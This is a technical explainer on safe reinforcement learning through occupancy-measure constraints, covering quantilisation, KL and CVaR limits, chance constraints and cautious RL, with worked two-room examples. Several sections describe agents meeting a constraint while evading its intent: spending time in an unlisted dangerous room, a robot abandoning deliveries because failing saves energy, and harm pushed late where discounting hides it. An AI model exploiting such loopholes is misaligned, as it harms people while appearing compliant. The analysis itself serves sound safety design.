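If the new policy's occupancy d(s,a) is at most C times the trusted policy's occupancy d₀(s,a) for every state-action pair, then its expected cost is also at most C times that of the trusted policy. This holds for any nonnegative cost function c, so the guarantee covers dangers that nobody thought to list. No looser constraint would achieve this, because if d(s,a) exceeded C·d₀(s,a) for even one pair, a cost of 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere would break the guarantee.

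AI safety researchers call this idea quantilisation. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on AI risk, proposed it in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximise a utility function. A utility maximiser might make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A 0.1-quantiliser instead ranks actions from a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and no strategy with the same guarantee does better.

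When there is only one decision to make, the occupancy constraint leads to the same rule. If each action's probability may be at most 10 times its trusted probability, the best plan raises the best action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which selects exactly the top 10% of the trusted distribution.

With many steps, the flow constraints also limit the occupancy, because the agent can only reach good states through the states that lead to them. In the two-room example, let the trusted policy choose L with probability 0.1 at every step, so that d₀(L) = 0.09, and let C = 3. The occupancy LP then gives d(L) = 0.27. From room C the agent chooses L with probability 0.374 instead of 0.1, and from room L it behaves as the trusted policy does. The reward triples, and if each step in L does some hidden harm, that harm triples too.

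In Vanessa Kosoy's version for finite MDPs, the agent maximises its expected reward minus a constant times the largest ratio d(s)/d₀(s) over all states, instead of fixing C in advance. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) showed that an exact solution can be computed in polynomial time, so a policy with this kind of caution is not much harder to compute than an ordinary plan.

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If the operators cause a serious accident once in a million steps, a cap with C = 10 allows up to ten in the same number of steps. The cap also rules out everything the operators never do, including improvements. Because it only limits harms, it doesn't protect benefits that the reward function omits. For example, if the operators regularly inspect the brakes and the reward function gives no credit for it, the new policy may stop inspecting them.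 A floor of the form d(s,a) ≥ k·d₀(s,a), with k below 1, would prevent this and is also linear.

MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes each of n choices up to 10 times as likely as before, it can make a particular sequence of choices up to 10ⁿ times as likely. The occupancy constraint avoids this problem for costs that add up over steps, but not for costs that depend on the whole sequence.

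### Limits on divergence

Another way to stay near the trusted policy is to limit a divergence between the two occupancy measures:

D(d‖d₀) ≤ ε.

All f-divergences D(d‖d₀) are convex in the occupancy d, so an upper bound on D(d‖d₀) is a convex constraint, though usually not a linear one. For the KL divergence, D(d‖d₀) = Σ d ln(d/d₀).

A KL limit is much weaker protection against unknown costs than a cap on the ratio d/d₀. It limits the average of ln(d/d₀), weighted by d, so a rare state can have a very large ratio without adding much to the divergence. In the two-room example with C = 3, the KL divergence between the new and trusted state occupancies is 0.136. Suppose that in a different MDP the trusted policy spends a millionth of its time in a disastrous state, and a new policy raises that share to 1% and scales down the other occupancies evenly. The KL divergence is only 0.082, although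 the agent spends ten thousand times as long in the disastrous state. A limit on total variation, which is half the sum of |d − d₀|, gives a firmer guarantee. If total variation is at most ε and no step can cost more than c_max, the expected cost per step rises by at most ε·c_max, though the designer still needs to know c_max to calculate this bound.

Convex functions of occupancy can also go into the objective as penalties, as Junyu Zhang and colleagues do. Some simple requirements are not convex. For example, a rule that the agent must spend either less than 5% or more than 50% of its time in L allows 4% and 60% but not their average, 32%.

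### The price of a limit

In the two-room example, the normalised reward is d(L) itself. A cap of d(L) ≤ 0.3 therefore lowers the best possible value from 0.9 to 0.3, and the best return from 9 to 3. The dual gives the price of the cap at the margin. Limiting the occupancy of a set U of unsafe states to κ adds one unknown to the value LP, a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

minimise (1−γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) + κλ
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λ·1(s in U) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every s and a,

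where 1(s in U) equals 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the rest. The agent now pays a fine of λ for each unsafe step. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the general form, with one multiplier per constraint.

In the two-room example, the agent now earns 1−λ for each step in L. If λ is at most 1, always choosing L is still optimal, so V(C) = 9(1−λ) and the objective is 0.9(1−λ) + 0.3λ = 0.9 − 0.6λ. If λ is above 1, the agent stays in C, so V(C) = 0 and the objective is 0.3λ. The objective reaches its minimum of 0.3 at λ = 1, which equals the best value of the occupancy LP.

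A multiplier of 1 means that raising the cap from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the normalised reward by 0.01 and the return by 0.1. The multiplier is 1 for any cap below 0.9 and zero for any cap above it. In larger MDPs it usually falls in several stages as the cap loosens, because the agent first uses its dangerous time where it earns the most reward. A designer can use the multipliers to see which limits would raise the reward most if loosened slightly. But they can't replace the limits, because a penalty of 1 per step leaves the agent indifferent, just as the earlier fixed penalty did.

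### Limits that no policy can meet

Now suppose the designer asks for d(C) ≤ 0.05. Step 0 alone contributes 0.1, so no policy can comply. In the value LP, a fine of λ on each step in C gives V(C) = 9 − λ, and the objective becomes

0.1(9 − λ) + 0.05λ = 0.9 − 0.05λ,

which falls without limit as λ grows. A learning algorithm that raises the multiplier whenever the agent exceeds the limit will go on raising it forever.

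A cap of exactly 0.1 is feasible, but only the agent that always chooses L meets it. The objective is then 0.9 for every λ, so every multiplier is optimal and the multiplier's value is meaningless. To exclude such cases, theorems about constrained learning often assume that a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one that meets every limit with room to spare. Li and colleagues' algorithm keeps every policy it tries within the limits with high probability, even during training, but it needs a strictly safe policy and that policy's costs at the outset. For a self-driving car, they suggest a conservative rule-based controller with strict speed limits. If neither the policy nor its costs are known, a modified version learns them first, and its total violation of the limits stays below a constant however long training lasts.

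With a known model, a designer can check in advance whether a single cap is feasible by solving an ordinary MDP with a reward of −1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The solution gives the smallest occupancy of the unsafe set that any policy can achieve. Several limits can each be feasible alone but not together, such as d(L) ≥ 0.5 and d(C) ≥ 0.6, so they need a joint check, which is a linear program. Feasibility can also depend on the starting distribution. A cap of d(L) ≤ 0.05 is easy to meet if runs start in C and impossible if they start in L. A cap relative to a trusted policy in the same MDP is always feasible, because the trusted policy meets it.

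### How much randomness does a limit require?

Each added linear limit introduces at most one extra random choice. This follows from the same counting argument that makes the corners deterministic in an ordinary MDP. Adding a slack variable to each of m limits turns the limits into equations, so a corner can have up to |S| + m positive variables instead of |S|. If the agent visits every state, each state needs one positive variable for its first action, which leaves at most m for additional actions. If a limit has slack, its slack variable is one of those m, so only limits that the policy meets exactly can add randomness.

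In the two-room example, the cap d(L) ≤ 0.3 cuts the triangle of occupancy measures and creates two new corners:

- From C, the agent chooses L with probability 0.476, and from L it always goes straight back.
- From C, the agent chooses L with probability 0.048, and from L it never leaves.

Both policies randomise in C only. The policy that chooses L with probability 1/3 at every step randomises in both rooms, and its occupancy lies on the line between theirs. All three have a return of 3, and the cap does not favour short visits to L over a permanent move there.

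*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) proves a similar bound for trials that use the results so far to choose the next patient's treatment. Some optimal policy has at most as many random actions as there are constraints. If every state has its own cap, however, the number of constraints m equals |S|, so an optimal policy may have to randomise in many states.

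An agent can also randomise once, at the start of a run, and then follow a deterministic policy. For a sensor network with long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that randomising over r+1 deterministic policies is enough, where r is the number of independent constraints that hold exactly at the optimum. The classical bound counts all constraints, including redundant ones. In the two-room example, with probability 1/3 the agent would choose L throughout the run, and otherwise it would stay in C. This meets the cap on average, although a third of runs spend all but the first step in L.

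### From "never enter" to a share of time

A common safety requirement is that the agent should almost never enter a certain region. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) calls a policy (1−δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent is in the safe set at every step of a run. This requirement applies to whole runs, so occupancy alone does not determine whether a policy meets it. The paper replaces it with a limit on discounted time outside the safe set, strict enough to guarantee the original requirement up to a chosen step T.

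Let U be the set of unsafe states. The chance of at least one unsafe step by time T is at most the sum of the chances at each step, a fact known as the union bound:

P(any unsafe step by T) ≤ Σ P(sₜ in U), with t running from 0 to T.

No weight γᵗ in this range is smaller than γᵀ, so multiplying each term by γᵗ and the whole sum by γ^(−T) cannot make the right-hand side smaller. Extending the sum to infinity can't either. The discounted sum is then d(U)/(1−γ), and so

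P(any unsafe step by T) ≤ d(U)·γ^(−T)/(1−γ).

To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to require d(U) ≤ δ·γᵀ(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.000037. Other choices give very different limits:

| γ | T | Limit on d(U) for a 1% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00035 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.000037 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.0000000043 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0000037 |

In the third row, the guarantee has to last much longer than the discount factor's effective horizon. The limit is loosest at γ = T/(T+1), where it is roughly δ/(2.7·T). For runs of fixed length without discounting, Paternain and colleagues require the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most δ. With T = 100, unsafe steps can then make up an average of at most 0.0001 of the run, which is about 2.7 times the discounted limit.

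The replacement may forbid many policies that meet the original requirement. Suppose first that each of the 101 steps from 0 to 100 is unsafe with the same probability, independently of the others. The original 1% requirement allows a probability of 0.0000995 per step and the undiscounted replacement allows 0.0000990, so the replacement is only slightly stricter. Now suppose instead that an agent either stays safe throughout or enters U at step 1 and never leaves. The original requirement allows the agent to enter U in 1% of runs, but the replacement counts all 100 unsafe steps and allows it in only 0.01% of runs. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement can reduce reward, and that it may be impossible to bound the loss without knowing more about the MDP.

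Paternain and colleagues show that the discounted limit is feasible if some policy is safe enough over an endless run. For γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 0.01, a policy is safe enough if its chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most 0.0037%. The guarantee covers only the first T steps. They attribute this to endless runs rather than to their method, because a system with Gaussian noise has some chance of leaving the safe set at every step. The guarantee also applies only to the finished policy, not to the policies the agent tries during training.

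The replacement is much easier to optimise than the original because its multiplier acts as a bonus for each step in the safe set, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the adjusted reward. If a strictly safe policy exists, Paternain and colleagues prove that strong duality holds when the agent may use any policy. A neural network can represent only some policies, so a gap remains, but a sufficiently expressive network makes it as small as desired.

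An engineer can test the finished policy without using the stricter occupancy limit. If 300 independent runs up to step 100 contain no unsafe step, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a run containing one is below 1%. Verifying with the same confidence that occupancy is at most 0.000037 would take about 80,000 runs, if one state is sampled from each.

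## Which safety requirements do occupancy constraints miss?

Occupancy is an average over runs and over time. A cap on d(L) limits the average share of time the agent spends in L, but not how that time is spread across runs or when it occurs within a run.

Suppose each episode ends with probability 0.1 after every step, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with d(L) = 0.3 then spends an average of 3 steps per episode in L. One such agent, the "visitor", chooses L with probability 1/3 at every step. Another, the "settler", chooses L with probability 1/21 when in C and never leaves L.

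Let p be the probability of choosing L from C, and h the chance that an agent now in C reaches L before the episode ends. The episode must continue, and the agent must then either move to L or stay in C and reach L later, so h = 0.9[p + (1−p)h]. Solving for h gives 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is 75% for the visitor and 30% for the settler.

| | Visitor | Settler |
|---|---|---|
| d(L) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Episodes that enter L | 75% | 30% |
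| Average steps in L, in episodes that enter it | 4 | 10 |
| Episodes with 20 or more steps in L | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Average steps in L, in the worst 5% of episodes | 13.4 | 27.0 |

Which agent is safer depends on the kind of harm. If a single entry causes the damage, as when a robot contaminates a sterile room, the settler is safer. If the damage comes from a large dose within one episode, as with radiation, the visitor is safer. If only the total over many episodes matters, as with emissions from a fleet of vehicles, the two are equally safe and occupancy is the right measure.

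### Adding memory to the state

The standard fix is to record more history in the state, here with a flag that turns on when the agent first enters L and stays on for the rest of the episode. Room C then splits into two states, "C, never entered L" and "C, has entered L", so the MDP has three states instead of two.

The chance of ever entering L is now linear in occupancy. An episode ends at step t with probability 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ, which is exactly the weight that occupancy gives to step t. So d(s) is also the probability that an episode ends in state s. The flag is up at the end exactly when the agent has entered L at some point, and therefore

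P(ever enter L) = Σ d(s), summed over the states with the flag up.

A limit on this sum is one more linear constraint in the occupancy LP of the larger MDP. If the designer allows entry in at most 10% of episodes, the best policy moves from C to L with probability 1/81 at each step and then stays in L, which gives a return of 1.

The same idea works without discounting when runs have a fixed length. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses a variable that starts at 1, drops to 0 at the first unsafe step and stays there. Its expected value at the last step is the probability that the whole run was safe. The paper's linear programs find the right penalty for failure, then find the policy with the lowest expected cost and the safest policy among those that are optimal under that penalty. The agent picks one of these two at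 random at the start of each run. Unlike the union bound, this method is exact. According to *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), this one bit of memory and a mixture of two deterministic policies are enough for an optimal solution.

Adding these variables to the state makes the linear program larger. A flag at most doubles the number of states, or triples it if the agent must also reach a target, because the variable then needs a third value for "arrived safely". Ten separate flags can multiply the number of states by 1,024, and a record of the cost so far, rounded to 100 levels, can multiply it by 100.

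A limit on the chance of failure also gives the agent no reason to leave L once the flag is set, because nothing it does afterwards can make that episode count as a worse failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that must reach its target safely in 60% of runs and otherwise save energy. Under the usual formulation, the robot sometimes gives up on the delivery because failing uses less energy.

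One alternative counts only the energy used in successful runs. Over 1,000 simulated runs, it lowered the average energy use of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7. Counting energy this way removes the incentive to fail, but it doesn't always create one to succeed. In the smallest example, doing nothing uses no energy and fails, while trying uses 1 unit and succeeds half the time, and the required success rate is 25%. Under the usual objective, the best policy is to try half the time. Always trying only ties with that policy under the alternative. The method also needs to track both the flag and the energy used so far, so 10,000 safe grid squares and 100 levels of energy use make about a million states.

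### Limits on every run, and on the worst runs

Now suppose no episode may include more than 3 steps in L. A memoryless agent that sometimes moves from C to L cannot guarantee this, since it always has some chance of staying longer or coming back. It can comply only by never entering L, which gives a return of 0. An agent that counts its steps in L can go there at once, stay for 3 steps and then go back to C for good, which gives a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 2.44. If the state includes this count, the limit becomes a linear constraint again, requiring zero occupancy for states with a count above 3.

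Designers who can accept some bad episodes may prefer to limit how bad they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β is the average cost in the worst fraction β of cases. The last row of the table above gives it for β = 0.05, with the number of steps in L as the cost. For a random cost Z,

CVaR(Z) = the smallest value, over all t, of t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/β.

The best t is roughly the number of steps in L that only a fraction β of cases exceed, which in this example is 10 for the visitor and 18 for the settler. For a fixed t, only the excess over t is random, and its expected value is the expected number of steps in L after the count reaches t. That expected value is linear in the occupancy of the enlarged MDP, so a designer can solve one linear program for each candidate t and keep the best solution.

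Limiting the average occupancy does limit the tail a little. If the average is 3 steps, the worst 5% of episodes cannot average more than 3/0.05 = 60 steps. But this bound is more than twice the settler's figure and more than four times the visitor's.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

CVaR belongs to a larger family of risk measures, the optimized certainty equivalents, which replace the term max(Z − t, 0)/β with other functions of Z − t. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses them in both the objective and the constraints of a CMDP. It applies them to the cost of a single step drawn from the occupancy measure, instead of the total cost of a run, so the state needs no extra memory.

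Lee and colleagues' measure distinguishes frequent mild harm from rare severe harm. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 1 on 10% of steps and another incurs a cost of 10 on 1% of steps. Both average 0.1 per step, but the worst 5% of steps average 1 under the first policy and 2 under the second. The measure depends on the policy only through d, so it cannot distinguish the visitor from the settler, which have the same d. Lee and colleagues state that it captures risk per step, not the risk of a high total cost.

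If every step costs either 0 or 1, the per-step CVaR equals d(U)/β, up to a maximum of 1, where U is the set of costly states. Limiting it therefore only caps the occupancy of U. For example, a CVaR limit of 0.5 at β = 0.05 is the same as an occupancy cap of 0.025.

With graded costs, a CVaR limit is harder to handle than a cap because it is not convex in d. If one policy costs exactly 1 at every step, and another costs 2.5 for 2% of the time and nothing otherwise, each has a CVaR of 1 at the 5% level. An even mixture of their occupancies has a CVaR of 1.3, so both policies meet a limit of 1 but their mixture breaks it. For any fixed t, however, the constraint is an ordinary cost budget, and Lee and colleagues can apply the strong duality result of Paternain and colleagues if a strictly safe policy exists. They leave open whether strong duality holds for the full problem without extra conditions.

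Their algorithm trains a policy with any standard method on a reward adjusted for the current t and multipliers. It then runs the policy, makes small updates to t and the multipliers, and repeats. In four simulated navigation tasks, an agent trained without constraints had an average cost per episode of between 38 and 207, depending on the task, and the algorithm reduced this to zero in all four. The reward rose in one task and fell in the other three, most sharply in a button-pressing task, where it dropped from 24.3 to 2.6.

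These tasks had costs of 0 or 1 and a baseline that ignored cost, so they are better evidence that a strict occupancy cap works than that risk aversion helps. The averages also cover only ten episodes, and ten episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to a quarter of all episodes. The tests with speed limits are more informative about risk because speed is a graded cost. In those tests, t settled at the speed that the trained robot exceeded a fraction β of the time, as the theory predicts.

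### A few real runs

A robot may be deployed only once, and even a large test covers a limited number of runs. This matters for nonlinear functions of occupancy, such as divergences from a trusted policy. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, showed that optimising a convex function of the expected occupancy is not the same as optimising the function's average value over a few real runs. A convex penalty averaged over runs is at least as large as the penalty at the average occupancy, and can be much larger.

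In an endless, discounted version of the two-room example, the penalty could be (x − 0.3)², where x is the discounted share of time in L. One agent, as before, always chooses L in a third of its runs and stays in C in the others, so the penalty on its expected occupancy is zero. But x is either 0.9 or 0 in any single run, and the average penalty per run is 0.18. A second agent follows a fixed timetable of visits to L whose discount weights add up to 0.3, so it has no penalty in any run. The penalty on expected occupancy is zero for both agents, so it doesn't favor the timetable. If the penalty instead applies to the pooled occupancy of K independent runs, the first agent's average penalty is 0.18/K, so the problem shrinks as K grows.

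Mutti and colleagues tested this on tiny MDPs. In one, an agent had 12 steps to divide its time between two states in the same proportions as an expert, 1/3 and 2/3. The policy optimised for single runs matched the expert every time, while the policy optimised for expected occupancy sometimes missed. To match the proportions, the agent has to remember where it has been. In general, the loss from optimising for expected occupancy shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the number of runs, n, grows. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, added that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for a single run, but that finding it is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

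They list linear constraints among the problems where the number of runs makes no difference. This is true of expected values because the expected share of time in L is the same for one run as for a million. But meeting the limit in expectation doesn't guarantee that any particular run meets it.

The 2022 paper suggested that the gap would fade in endless runs. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it can persist under discounting, because early steps weigh so heavily that chance differences never average out. For long-run averages, the gap disappears in unichain MDPs, where every run of a fixed memoryless policy ends up spending the same proportion of time in each state. It can remain when runs get stuck in different groups of states. For example, if a robot either docks safely or falls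 down a stairwell and then stays there, each run spends all its long-run time in one of the two places, while the average divides that time between them.

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) optimises for a single run by adding the occupancy accumulated so far to the state. With γ = 0.9, no two histories give the same running occupancy, so two rooms and 100 steps produce more than 10³⁰ states. The method avoids listing them all by running 4,000 iterations of tree search from the agent's current state before each step. It beat the policy optimised for expected occupancy in eight of nine tests and tied in the ninth. In the test closest to a safety problem, which penalised the worst of three costs, the average penalty fell from 1.17 to 1.07. The method needs a simulator, and its record of past occupancy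 becomes unwieldy in large MDPs.

### Order and history

Suppose a hospital robot must disinfect its gripper between patients. Its occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends disinfecting, but not whether it does so at the right moments. The robot could meet a minimum share by disinfecting fifty times at night. Adding a flag to the state for "gripper used since last cleaned" solves this, because the constraint can then require zero occupancy for treating a new patient with the flag up.

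More complicated rules need more memory than a flag provides. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state as events occur and selects the reward function to match. Linear temporal logic expresses rules with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to state an objective and proved that reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express tasks that the other cannot. They argue that no formalism in their comparison is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. In practice, the difficulty of enforcing a rule with occupancy constraints depends on how much history the rule needs. If an automaton with k states can track that history, the MDP's state space grows by at most a factor of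 k and the program stays linear.

### Harm late in time

Discounting gives late harm little weight. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in C until step 43 and then moves to L forever has d(L) = 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097, so it meets a cap of 0.01. With γ = 0.99, it can make the move at step 459. This weighting is reasonable if γ is the chance that an episode continues, since only about 1% of episodes would last long enough to reach L. But γ is often a mathematical convenience, and the machine keeps running in L.

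*Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) studies systems that engineers cannot reset after each run. It uses the same kind of limit as Paternain and colleagues, but the printed version is too loose. For γ = 0.99, T = 100 and a 1% failure rate, it allows an unsafe occupancy of nearly 0.01. An agent that was unsafe only at step 100 of every run would have an unsafe occupancy of 0.0037, so it would meet this limit despite failing every time. The correct limit is 0.000037, as derived earlier.

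Long-run averages have the opposite weakness, since an agent that spends its first million steps in L and the rest of an endless run in C has a long-run share of zero in L. A designer could use a higher discount factor for costs than for rewards, but each discount factor gives a policy a different occupancy measure, so costs and rewards no longer fit into one linear program over a single d. The per-step CVaR of Lee and colleagues helps if β is very small, because as β approaches zero, the CVaR approaches the worst cost that can occur at any step, however late.

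### Hidden states

So far the agent has known which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, it receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which may be the same in several states. A constraint that limits time near visible people doesn't protect someone hidden behind a shelf.

The set of achievable occupancies also changes shape if the agent cannot tell C from L. A memoryless policy must then choose L with the same probability p in both rooms, so d(L) = 0.9p and d(C→L) = p(1 − 0.9p). The value of d(C→L) is 0 at p = 0 and 0.1 at p = 1, but at p = ½ it is 0.275 rather than the midpoint, 0.05. The achievable occupancies therefore lie on a curve instead of filling a polygon, and the occupancy LP may return a solution that no memoryless policy can carry out.

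An agent that tosses a coin at the start and remembers the result does reach the midpoint. So memory enlarges the set of achievable occupancies when states are hidden, but not when they are visible. The usual fix is to replace the state with the agent's belief, the probability of each hidden state given everything it has observed. Beliefs can take infinitely many values, so the linear program is generally no longer finite.

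### Dangers nobody listed

Extra memory cannot help when the designer leaves a dangerous state off the list of unsafe states. Suppose the example has a third room, M, which is as dangerous as L but isn't on the list, and which gives a reward of 0.99 per step. With d(L) capped at 0.3, the best policy spends 0.3 of its time in L and 0.6 in M. The agent meets the cap but is in danger 0.9 of the time, the same as without a cap.

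The cap's multiplier is 1 without M but falls to 0.01 with M, because the agent can get almost as much reward in M as in L. M may be harmless, but a near-zero multiplier for a cap on a region expected to give high reward is a reason to check where the agent spends its time instead. A cap relative to a trusted policy gives stronger protection because it also limits time in M.

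## What did Junyu Zhang and colleagues add with risk measured on occupancy?

An occupancy limit separates permitted policies from forbidden ones but treats all the permitted ones alike. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, Junyu Zhang and colleagues instead subtract a penalty that depends on the whole occupancy measure. In terms of the unnormalised measure λ = d/(1−γ), their problem is

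maximise Σ r(s,a) λ(s,a) − c·ρ(λ)
subject to the flow constraints, with no λ(s,a) negative.

The function ρ, which they call "caution", assigns a level of risk to each occupancy measure, and the number c > 0 sets its weight. If ρ is convex, the problem is a convex program over the same polytope as the occupancy LP. The optimum need not be at a corner of the polytope, so the best policy may be stochastic even without added constraints.

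The first sum is the return, which is 10·d(L) in the two-room example. The worked numbers for that example use the objective divided by 10, so their reward is d(L) and their c is a tenth of the paper's.

### Why not measure risk on the return?

The usual way to make an agent cautious is to apply a risk measure to its return, for example by maximising the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The agent may then want to abandon the best plan halfway through, a problem known as time inconsistency. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a sure payoff of 10 or to a choice between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 2 or 8 with equal probability. The agent maximises the mean minus 0.2 times the variance.

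| Plan if the choice arises | Value before the toss | Value once the choice has arisen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 4 | 5.20 | 4.00 |
| Gamble | 5.35 | 3.20 |

Gambling is the better plan before the toss, but the sure 4 is better once the choice has arisen. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last decision, so it would choose the sure 4 and miss the best initial plan. Researchers have tried modified Bellman equations, multi-stage schemes and direct policy search, but according to Junyu Zhang and colleagues, none of these reaches near-optimal solutions in polynomial time, even for finite MDPs.

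Caution avoids this computational problem because the program chooses the whole occupancy measure at once, judged from the start, instead of working backwards. The inconsistency remains, though. The "settler" meets the cap d(L) ≤ 0.3 by entering L rarely and then never leaving. If it solved the same problem again on reaching L, counting discounted time from that moment, staying for good would give an occupancy of 1 and break the cap. A designer who uses occupancy therefore has to commit the agent to the original plan.

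### Four families of caution

**Barriers** keep the agent away from a limit. To hold it in a safe set for more than a share 1−δ of the time, the paper uses

ρ = −ln( d(safe set) − (1−δ) ),

which grows without bound as the time in the safe set falls towards 1−δ. If the agent has several jobs, each with a minimum return bⱼ, the penalty is −Σ ln(Jⱼ − bⱼ).

**Peak risk** is the largest of several risks, ρ = maxⱼ fⱼ(λ). Each fⱼ might be the share of time spent in one danger area, so the peak is taken over areas rather than over time. Each fⱼ could also be the negative of the return on one task, so the agent's worst task determines the risk. When every fⱼ is linear, adding one variable turns the problem back into a linear program.

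**Variance** has the formula

ρ = Σ R(s,a) d(s,a) − ( Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) )²,

where R(s,a) is the expected square of the reward. This is the variance of the reward on one step drawn from the occupancy measure, not the variance of the return. Lee and colleagues later made the same choice for CVaR.

Penalizing **divergence from a prior** keeps the agent near an occupancy measure d₀ learned from demonstrations or an earlier policy. The paper uses the KL divergence, ρ = Σ d ln(d/d₀), and a version over states alone for demonstrations that do not record actions.

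The four give very different results in the two-room example. For the divergence, the prior is the trusted policy used earlier, which spends 0.09 of its time in L.

| Caution | ρ in the two-room example | Best d(L) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier at 0.3 | −ln(0.3 − d(L)) | 0.3 − c, or 0 if c is above 0.3 |
| Peak risk, with L the only danger area | d(L) | 0.9 if c < 1, 0 if c > 1 |
| Variance | d(L)·(1 − d(L)) | 0.9 if c < 10, 0 if c > 10 |
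| KL divergence over states | relative to d₀(L) = 0.09 | 0.21 at c = 1, 0.42 at c = 0.5, 0.9 at c = 0.2 |

With a single danger area, peak risk is a fixed penalty per step, so it makes the agent jump from one extreme to the other in the same way. The KL penalty moves the agent gradually, but a designer who wants d(L) = 0.3 would have to work out that c should be about 0.68. Only the barrier lets the designer set the limit directly.

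Variance is a poor measure of danger here. An agent that always chooses L has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for an agent that keeps d(L) at 0.3, because always choosing L makes the reward more predictable. Variance is also concave in d, so subtracting it gives a convex objective, which has a maximum at a corner of the polytope. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, so a variance penalty never forces the agent to randomise.

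### The algorithm, step by step

The learner does not know the transition probabilities but has a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state and action and return a reward and a next state. As in the derivation of the occupancy LP, each flow constraint gets a multiplier V(s). The problem becomes a search for a saddle point of

Σ r(s,a) λ(s,a) − c·ρ(λ) + Σ V(s) [ μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) λ(s′,a′) − Σₐ λ(s,a) ],

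where λ makes the expression as large as possible and V makes it as small as possible. During the search, λ can be any nonnegative set of weights that sums to 1/(1−γ), whether or not it satisfies the flow constraints. At the saddle point, V is the value function for an adjusted reward, r minus c times the slope of ρ.

The algorithm starts with equal weight on every state-action pair and repeats four steps:

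1. Mix the current occupancy with a little uniform noise, ζ(s,a) = (1−δ)(1−γ)λ(s,a) + δ/(|S||A|), where δ is now a small mixing weight. Draw a pair (s,a) from ζ, and separately draw a starting state s₀.
2. Ask the generative model for a reward r and a next state s′.
3. Update the values. With w = λ(s,a)/ζ(s,a) to correct for the sampling, lower V(s₀) by α, lower V(s′) by αγw and raise V(s) by αw, where α is a step size. Then clip every value to a fixed range.
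4. Update the occupancies. The sampled pair gets the score [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]/ζ(s,a) and every other pair gets zero. Subtract c times the slope of ρ from each score, multiply each λ(s,a) by the exponential of β times its score, where β is another step size, and rescale so that the total is again 1/(1−γ).

After T rounds, the algorithm averages all its λs and recovers a policy from the average by the usual division. The convergence theorem applies to this average, not to the last iterate.

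V(s) acts as a penalty on time spent in s. If λ gives s more time than the transitions into s can supply, step 3 raises V(s) on average, and step 4 then moves time elsewhere. The multiplication in step 4 keeps every occupancy positive and comes from penalising the KL divergence between successive λs, which suits distributions and gives a tighter bound than ordinary gradient steps. The full algorithm also subtracts two constants from the scores so that none is positive, as the proof requires. On average the constants lower all the scores equally, and the rescaling removes their effect.

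The paper assumes a uniform starting distribution "without loss of generality". That is true when the objective is reward alone, but adding a risk term, like adding an occupancy limit, can make the best policy depend on the starting distribution.

### How many samples?

Let ε be the allowed error in the objective, and let σ be a bound on the slope of ρ with respect to any entry of λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed is proportional to

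|S||A| ln(|S||A|) (1 + 2cσ)² / ( (1−γ)⁴ ε² ).

For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and cσ = 0, this comes to about 24 million samples, up to a constant factor, or 60,000 for each state-action pair. These values allow an error of up to a tenth of the largest possible return. Raising γ to 0.99 and keeping the error at a tenth of the largest return multiplies the number of samples by 100.

The near-linear growth with |S||A| matches the best possible for plain reward, so caution adds only a factor of (1 + 2cσ)². This factor can be large. The slope of the KL divergence grows without bound as an occupancy approaches zero, so the paper imposes a floor on the occupancies and suggests 10⁻¹⁵. With that floor, σ is about 3.6 in this example, and setting the paper's c to 1 raises the 24 million to about 1.6 billion.

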